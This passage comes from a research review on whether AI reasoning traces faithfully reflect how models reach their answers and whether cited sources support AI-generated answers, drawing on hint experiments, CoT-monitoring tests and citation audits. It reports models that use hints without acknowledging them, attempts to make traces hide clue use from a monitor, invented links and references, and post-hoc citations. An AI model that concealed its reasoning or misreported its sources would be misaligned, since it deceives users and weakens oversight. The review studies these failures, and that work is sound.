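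Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. For each clue, the researchers measured how often the model could work out the answer without writing a trace.

METR used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step in working the clue out. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A trace that attributes these numbers to a dream and then calculates 23 fails the strict definition but passes the relaxed one.

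METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without a reasoning trace. Only three plausibly failed the relaxed definition of faithfulness. Under the strict definition, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge from the traces, without seeing the clues, whether the model had used one. o3 flagged 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their use of clues, but could not overturn the result for hard clues.

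The set-up was artificial because METR wrote an unusual prompt to make models use the clues, many of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored more than 85% of the time. The runs with clues also involved harder problems than the runs without them, and o3 may have picked up on this difference instead of the clue.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* reports a similar result for 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints unfaithfully, but when a hint required computation, they followed it at close to the baseline rate.

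These results fit with Lanham and colleagues' finding, from editing traces, that the content mattered much more for algebra than for easy science questions. A user has better reason to trust the trace for a long calculation than for a simple fact, but many of the questions people ask are about simple facts. A model can give the diameter of the Moon without any working, and whatever it writes first may have no bearing on the answer. METR also warns that traces may not reveal simple influences, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

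### Do explanations help predict what a model will do?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint tests become less useful as hints stop misleading models. They instead measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In one pair, for example, each question describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease, and the two patients differ in one or two details.

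Five other language models acted as the observers. Each saw the first question and answer, and predicted the answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes questions but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

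Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction, with rates of about 6% to 9% for the leading companies' models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing the reasonable-sounding principle of "not taking active measures", but it did swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

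An explanation might help an observer simply because it is sensible, without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer:

| Family of the model being predicted | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
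| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the other models, which had no access to the first model's reasoning, produced explanations that achieved roughly 90% of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a good guess at why a model would give such an answer, with a small but real contribution from self-knowledge.

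The experiment also used only questions with two possible answers and used language models as the observers. Most users of question-answering systems receive free-text answers, which Mayne and colleagues regard as an open problem.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they ask different questions. Barez and colleagues ask whether a trace identifies the causes of an answer, and the evidence shows that it often doesn't. METR and Mayne and colleagues ask whether the text contains useful information about the model, which it usually does. A user who wants to know why the system gave a particular answer needs evidence of its causes, and a plausible trace doesn't provide that.

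### What does a summary leave out?

Most of the rates above come from full traces or complete responses, but users of the leading products usually see at most a summary of the trace. A summary can omit the deciding factor even when the trace mentions it. If traces mentioned the hint in 70% of the cases where it changed the answer, and summaries kept half of those mentions, users would learn about the hint in only 35% of those cases. A summary also can't be relied on to restore a cause the trace left out, because the model that writes the summary works from the trace.

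Summaries could also hide signs that a trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 without comment. A careful reader of the full trace could see that the answer didn't come from the written steps, but a summary might give only the 13. METR found that attempts to disguise the use of a clue made traces so odd that o3 could spot the attempts. A summary might remove that oddness.

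Summaries also make closed models harder to study. If outsiders can read only a summary and it doesn't mention a hint, they can't tell whether the trace or the summary left it out. Young could examine raw traces because the 12 models in *Lie to Me* were open. Young's rough keyword count found far fewer mentions of hints in final answers than in traces, so reading the answer is no substitute for reading the trace.

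When a model's reasoning trace is hidden, users can still ask for an explanation. Mayne and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion whether observers read explanations written for users or reasoning traces. This suggests that hiding the trace does not remove all the predictive value, though an explanation is not a replacement for the trace.

### Can training make justifications more faithful?

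Training models to reason seems to make them mention hints more often, even when the training isn't aimed at faithfulness. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports a similar gap for the professor hint, with 81.7% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B and 43.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so reasoning training may not account for the whole gap.

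Training models longer to give correct answers doesn't necessarily make their justifications faithful. According to Young, Anthropic's 2025 study found that this training improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This is roughly what one would expect if training rewards the answer but not an accurate account of how the model reached it.

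Researchers have also trained models directly to give faithful explanations. Barez and colleagues describe work by Tanneru and others that penalized inconsistencies between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. This partly worked, but on complex problems the models often reverted to plausible explanations that did not reflect the cause of the answer. Another method trains models to mention when they are exploiting a flaw in a task. Zaman and Srivastava doubt that anyone has shown that this carries over to other situations, because the test cases closely resembled the training data. A model could learn to mention professors and metadata without disclosing any more of the influences that matter in ordinary questions.

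Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a more general approach in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*. They would train models on sets of related questions, with a penalty when the answers don't fit together. Suppose a trace says that a patient's age decided the diagnosis. The trainer changes the age, asks again and checks whether the new answer is what the trace implies. A consistency score φ is 0 if it is and −1 if it isn't, and training tries to maximize:

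ordinary training objective + λ × average φ

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. The ordinary objective is still needed because without it a model could avoid contradictions by giving bland, overcautious answers. Pres and colleagues also accept that consistency may reduce accuracy somewhat, and cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. A model can also score well on consistency while being consistently wrong or biased.

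The paper argues for this approach without testing it, so it is still a conjecture that consistency training will generalize widely. The closest evidence is the experiment by Sun, Wang and colleagues, in which gains on one trace-based test did not always carry over to the others. Developers who train for faithfulness therefore need to check the model on tests they did not train on, because a higher score on the training test may show only that the model has learned to write the kind of justification that test rewards.

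## Do the cited sources support the answer?

Support is easier to test than faithfulness, because a tester needs only the answer and the pages it cites. How the model arrived at the answer doesn't matter. Most audits follow roughly the same steps:

1. Collect answers along with their citations.
2. Split each answer into sentences or atomic claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone.
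3. Download the text of the cited pages.
4. Pair each claim with those pages, and have a person or a language model judge whether they support it.
5. Report the share of claims, citations or whole answers that pass.

Each step involves choices, and audits of the same product have produced very different figures partly because they chose differently.

### The "according to this source" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) formalized the test that Worledge and colleagues later built on. A statement s, read at time t, is attributable to a source P if a generic reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s."

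In their main example, a system tells a user that George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. The user asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old." That sentence can't be tested alone because it doesn't identify the person or the date, so the tester first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth and the month of the album's release. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the statement passes.

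It's less clear how much of their own knowledge a reader may add. Suppose a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the answer says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the source supports the answer only for someone who knows that these three films make up the trilogy.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether the statement is true, and leave the quality of the source to separate checks.

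### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this test into two scores that a computer can calculate. Its benchmark, ALCE, uses a small language model, φ, that takes a passage and a statement and returns 1 if the statement follows from the passage and 0 if it doesn't.

*Citation recall* measures how much of the answer has full support. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and

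φ(all its cited passages together, statement) = 1

Otherwise it scores 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

*Citation precision* measures how many of the citations are useful. A citation scores 0 if its statement has a recall of 0. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, which requires both of these conditions:

- φ(this passage alone, statement) = 0
- φ(the statement's other passages together, statement) = 1

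The passage does not support the statement, and the other passages support the statement without it. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

Here is an invented answer about the Moon, with four statements and five citations, A to E:

| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon is about 3,475 km in diameter. | A gives the diameter. B is about tides. | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
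| It is about 384,400 km away on average and orbits the Earth in 27.3 days. | C gives only the distance. D gives only the orbital period. | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
| It formed about 4.5 billion years ago, when a Mars-sized body hit the Earth. | E gives the age but does not mention a collision. | 0 | E: 0 |
| It moves about 3.8 cm further away every year. | No citation | 0 | None |

citation recall = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 50%

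citation precision = (1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 60%

Neither C nor D supports the whole second statement, but both count because removing either one would leave the statement without full support. If B had also given the diameter, it would have scored 1 despite being redundant. Gao and colleagues allow redundant citations because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim.

The scoring is harsher on E, which gets no credit for supporting half of its statement. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) that gave a citation 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save money, the judges looked only at the first citation in each sentence.

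A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it, so Gao and colleagues also measured whether answers were fluent and correct. When they ran the benchmark in 2023, ChatGPT's citation recall was 51% on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

### How good are the judges?

Large audits need automatic judges because having people read tens of thousands of web pages would cost too much. Researchers usually check the judge on a small sample that people have labelled. ALCE's automatic judge matched human labels 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision.

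These checks may not hold once a developer uses the judge to improve a system. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On the sample that people also rated, the automatic score rose from 75.3 to 83.9, but the human score rose only from 74.7 to 79.3. Nearly half of the apparent improvement came from choosing answers that the judge overrated.

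People also disagree with each other about whether a source supports an answer. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judges on 45 submissions to the TREC evaluation, using three labels. On topics that people judged without seeing GPT-4o's label, the two agreed 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the humans. On other topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise could come from people deferring to GPT-4o.

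An independent person then re-judged 537 cases and agreed more with GPT-4o (0.27) than with the original human judges (0.07), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is some evidence in favour of GPT-4o, but both scores are weak.

More recent model judges can be too lenient or too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim had full support. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers had rejected. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims as unsupported after a human annotator had accepted them. It agreed with that annotator on 82.4% of claims, and with a second annotator on 94.1% of a different set.

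The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose the sources support 80 of 100 claims, and two judges each classify 90 of the claims correctly. One wrongly accepts ten unsupported claims and reports 90% support, while the other wrongly rejects ten supported claims and reports 70%.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, found this kind of difference among eight model judges. They built a report with 624 pairs of claims and citations, and inserted errors into about 60% of the claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook describes an infinite one. On factual support, the judges had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.75. F1 combines the share of supported pairs that a judge finds with the share of its "supported" verdicts that are right. The differences in F1 were within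 the margin of error, but judges with similar scores differed substantially in leniency. The test was unusually hard because the sources supported only 18.4% of the pairs, so the same judges may well do better on ordinary answers.

### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Google says more than two billion people see them. Three groups audited them in 2026 and got very different results.

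Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into atomic claims and compared each claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited. It judged 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews:

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
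|---|---|---|
| A source clearly supports the claim | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The sources support it in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m., the time a source gave for the 2025 ceremony |
| The sources conflict | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out in 2024, where one source has 2023 and another 2024 |
| A source contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, though the source describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
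| No source mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |

The last three rows add up to the headline figure of 11.0% unsupported. Counting the vaguer matches as failures too would raise it to 15.4%. Two annotators checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98. The step that extracted the claims was less reliable. In a sample of 100 overviews, it missed about 17% of the facts, which therefore never received a verdict.

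Some of the 11.0% is probably not Google's fault. The researchers did not download pages from social media sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, so a claim that only a Reddit thread supported would have counted as unsupported. If the pages they skipped supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecast pages had also often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them, and the support rate in the climate category was only 48%.

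In the second audit, the start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions from OpenAI. The newspaper's article, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

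*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, presents the numbers a little differently. In the February round, Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews, of which 1,472 were correct. Of those correct overviews, 842 (57%) contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to the newspaper's figure. But Webb's 37% and 56% come from a comparison of only 158 questions, and they are shares of all the overviews, including those with wrong answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The evidence that support got worse therefore comes from a much smaller sample than the 4,326 searches in the newspaper article suggest.

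Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that the study "has serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers. This mostly answers the objection about wrong answers, which has little bearing on whether a page supports a claim. It doesn't show that the questions are typical, and according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed.

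Oumi also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells tools for building AI models, and the post about the study promotes them. The judge was HallOumi++, an Oumi model for detecting unsupported claims, and a high rate of such claims helps advertise a product that detects them. Oumi's staff checked the judge by hand on 25 accurate overviews and found few errors, but outsiders can't repeat the test with the same model because Oumi hasn't released it.

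The third audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), used 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations. The researchers submitted them to Google in September 2026 and obtained 3,474 usable overviews. They compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, using HallOumi, an earlier, public version of Oumi's judge. In one overview, a parent whose child had bumped their head read that they should keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave this advice.

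HallOumi found support for 47.1% of the statements that it could check. The researchers also judged 100 statements themselves. HallOumi recognized 51 of the 67 statements that they considered supported, a *sensitivity* of 76.1%. It also recognized 30 of the 33 that they considered unsupported, a *specificity* of 90.9%. A standard formula from medical screening uses these rates to correct the result:

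corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 56.7%

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, mainly because the correction depends on only 100 human judgements. The estimate leaves out statements without citations. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements, and ALCE's recall would count each as a failure. Including them would lower the support rate to roughly 40%.

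### Research tools and news assistants

Google's overviews are short, whereas "deep research" tools run many searches and write long reports. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this additional work produces better citations. In August 2025, it tested nine configurations of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and You.com on 303 questions, some on controversial topics and others from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

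For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks the sources that each statement cites, and the other marks the sources that actually support it. Comparing the grids gives two scores:

citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement ÷ all pairs in which a source supports a statement

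A low thoroughness score means the system found good evidence but didn't link it to the right statements. Venkit and colleagues also measured the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not the statement cited them. For the deep research tools, this share ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. GPT-5's deep research mode had a citation accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 31.4% for its ordinary web search.

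Perplexity's 97.5% is hard to reconcile with its other results. Its deep research answers had about six citations each, and the judge found 58% of them accurate. For both percentages to be right, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The judge's verdicts also correlated with human verdicts at only 0.62. The large gap between the best and worst tools is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

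More searching can make support worse. Leung and colleagues describe an experiment by Onweller and others on 14 models, in which factual support fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The EBU's press release (2025) defines these as "missing, misleading, or incorrect attributions", so the category includes more than sources that fail to support the answer. The full report by the EBU and BBC gives a rate of 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. These results are now mainly of historical interest because companies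 have since replaced the models behind these products.

### Links and references that do not exist

A citation can't support an answer if the page it links to doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open. The researchers classified a failed link as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy showing that the page once existed, and as invented if it didn't. Invented links made up 3% to 13% of all links.

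A stale link suggests that the system found a real page through an outdated search index, while an invented link suggests that the model wrote a plausible address itself. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research tool failed, but most of those were stale. Four other OpenAI models had no stale links, so all their failed links appeared to be invented. Gemini's deep research tool had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%, and gave the most links, about 113 per question.

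Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links conservative. But the estimates could also be too high, because the archive is incomplete and links to real pages it never saved would count as invented.

A second test covered 168,021 links that three models gave in response to questions from experts in 32 fields. The share that failed to open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

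Broken links are relatively easy to fix. When the researchers gave the three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers, the share of links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6% on the questions in this experiment. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. Even a perfect link checker can only confirm that a page exists.

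Models that write references from memory can do much worse. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which between 14% and 95% of the references were false. False references also reach published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and in one in 277 in early 2026. Language models probably caused much of the increase. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that false references are more common in fields where authors use AI more in their writing, though this is only a correlation.

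### Why do the figures differ so much?

The audits of whether pages support answers differ in almost every part of their design:

| Audit | Questions | Text that the judge compared with each claim | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Full text of all pages cited in the overview | 11.0% of claims |
| Webb (Oumi) | Difficult factual questions | The passages that Google's links pointed to | 33% of claims; 57% of correct answers had at least one |
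| Agnoli and colleagues | Health conversations | Pages attached to that statement | About 43% of cited statements |
| Venkit and colleagues | Debates and expert questions | All listed sources | 12.5% to 97.5% of relevant statements, for deep research tools |

The choice of unit alone can change the result. In the invented Moon answer, the sources fully support two of the four statements, or 50%. The same answer contains six atomic claims, and the sources support four of them, or 67%. If the whole answer is the unit, it fails because it contains at least one unsupported claim.

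A low failure rate per claim can therefore mean a high failure rate per answer. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and failures are independent, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that a seven-claim answer contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.89⁷, or about 56%.

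This calculation is only an illustration. Its result happens to match the newspaper's 56%, but it does not reconcile Xu and colleagues with Oumi, because Oumi's overviews averaged about three claims, not seven, and a third of the claims were unsupported, not 11%. Failures are also not independent. The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected averaged 12.9 claims, so the formula predicts that about 78% would contain a failure, but 58% did. Part of the gap arises because overviews vary in length, and part probably because failures tend to occur together in the same overviews.

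Question difficulty matters too, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the support rates found by Agnoli and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their rate was lower because their questions were harder. In their own data, however, support before correction fell only from 52.2% on the least complex questions to 46.3% on the most complex. Health was also the best category in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported, though it included only 74 overviews.

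A more likely explanation is how much text the judge could use. Suppose an overview cites a page about concussion beside one sentence, and that page also supports the next sentence, whose own citation does not. Xu and colleagues would count both sentences as supported, because they accept evidence from any of the citations. Agnoli and colleagues would reject the second. Their test is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking the link beside a sentence. Oumi's test was narrower still in one respect, because it used only the passage that Google's link highlighted and could miss evidence elsewhere on the cited page.

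Auditors also differ in how they handle pages they cannot read. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if its only evidence was on a social media page that they had not read. Agnoli and colleagues excluded such cases as indeterminate, which removed 10.9% of all statements. Venkit and colleagues dropped about 15% of pages, so a statement that depended on one of them could appear unsupported. Oumi kept only overviews for which it could find every cited passage, and these may not be typical.

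Finally, the judges make errors. Correcting for HallOumi's strictness raised the estimate from Agnoli and colleagues by almost ten percentage points. The other audits checked their judges but did not adjust their main figures for the judges' errors. Comparing the audits directly would require running several judges on the same overviews and pages. Until someone does that, we can't tell from the figures whether Google's citations improved or worsened between audits.

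### Are supported answers more accurate?

An answer can be wrong even if its sources support it, as with the mistyped Moon diameter, or right without their support. Oumi found a less clear case, in which Google's overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the correct year was 1986. Of the three pages the overview cited, one had no date, one was vague, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years.

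Changes that make answers more accurate can also make their citations support them less well. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions from memory, then used a program to attach the closest matching passage to each statement. These answers scored 18.6 on correctness, compared with 12.0 for answers written from retrieved passages, but their citation recall was 15.5%, compared with 51.1%. The model often wrote correct statements that did not resemble any of the passages available to cite.

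Support and accuracy appear modestly related in Oumi's data. The cited pages supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews, but about half of those in incorrect ones. Some difference is to be expected, since an incorrect overview contains at least one false claim, which a reliable page is unlikely to support.

Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's support rate and its combined score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews using criteria that physicians wrote for each HealthBench question. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

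The accuracy measure may hide part of a relationship between citation support and accuracy. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and incorrect statements for only 11%, but checking citations can't reveal what an answer omits. HallOumi's errors would also weaken any correlation. The comparison with uncited overviews avoids HallOumi's errors, but those overviews tended to answer longer and more complex questions.

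Still, the result gives users little reason to treat a well-supported health overview as a more accurate one. Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. Gemini may rely more on its parametric memory than on the pages, or it may write the answer first and look for matching citations afterwards. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. Doing so would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without the retrieved pages.

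## Did the system use the sources it cites?

As the Moon example showed, a source can support an answer without having been used to produce it, and a test of support can't detect this. That hardly matters to someone checking the Moon's diameter, but it matters more to a lawyer who gives a system this year's regulations and wants answers based on them. A model that answers from memory may get today's rule right and then miss the next amendment. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, add that legal and medical sources can be so complex that readers struggle to check support themselves.

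### Three ways to produce citations

Wallat and colleagues distinguish three methods, which differ in when the system finds the documents it cites:

| Method | Could the cited document have affected the answer? | What the system can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory, then a program searches for matching documents | No | The document exists and, if the program checks, supports the answer |
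| The model answers from retrieved documents, then a second search finds documents to cite | Only if the second search happens to return one of the original documents | The same |
| The model adds citations as it answers from retrieved documents | Yes | The document was in the prompt, if the program rejects citations to anything else |

Wallat and colleagues consider the first two methods unfaithful by design, because the citations don't reflect how the model wrote the answer. These methods can still help readers check an answer. The third method can produce faithful citations but doesn't guarantee them, since a model can ignore a document in its prompt and cite it anyway.

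Even a model that writes its own citations may write the answer before adding them. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations, followed by a version with them.

### What makes a citation faithful?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

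1. The cited document is one of those the system retrieved for the model.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

The third condition is that the system used the source. The second condition makes this definition of faithfulness stricter than one that only requires a citation to identify where a statement came from. If a model misreads a page and cites it, the citation is unfaithful by this definition, even though it correctly identifies the source of the mistake.

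Nobody can directly observe whether a model used the document it cites, so Wallat and colleagues propose two checks that a faithful citation should pass. Changing the relevant information in the cited document should make the model change its statement or reach it in another way. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

### Copying words into another passage

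Wallat and colleagues ran a version of the second check on Command R+:

1. They gave the model a question and five Wikipedia passages, and recorded its answer and citations.
2. They picked a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the phrase to the end of a different passage, without any facts to go with it.
4. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

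When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. A model might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they also measured how often it cited the same passage without them:

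attributable rate = share that cite the passage with the planted words − share that cite it without them

The main test took four words from a claim in the answer and planted them in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original prompt, and with randomness turned off the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for the claim. For random passages, the control rate had to be measured, and it was only 0.2%.

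The control made a big difference for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. When any citation of the altered passage counted, the rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words but 100% without them, because the researchers had chosen passages that the answer already cited. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the attributable rate was 10.6% to 19.7%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations of the same statement, so citations for other sentences probably don't explain their 55%.

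In the main test, the original model's attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wallat and colleagues also used. It was 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on other web pages.

Different citation formats may partly explain the gap between 57% and 14.0% on Natural Questions. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so a model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original source. Wallat and colleagues' examples include phrases with several citations, which would let a model cite both.

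Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared the original model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it in this way:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
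| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. All the models also received the same five passages. The agents normally run their own searches and might cite differently when they do.

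The lack of improvement isn't surprising. The training rewarded correct answers, and an agent could earn the full reward while citing the wrong passage.

### Does a moved citation show that the original source went unused?

In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

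Khan and Bhuyan's experiment can't establish their conclusion that the model cited a source it had not used. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger passage and then picked a citation by matching words. It may also have answered from memory, in which case neither passage was the source. Or the planted words may have helped to produce the new answer, which would make the new citation at least partly right. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could have cited the altered passage simply because it was told to answer from the passages, but they have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this applies.

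The result also reveals little about the original citation, since the model may well have used the Ledger passage before anyone altered the cartoon summary. The 14.0% is therefore the share of claims for which planted words could attract the citation. Neither this figure nor Wallat and colleagues' 57% is the share of ordinary citations that name a source the model didn't use.

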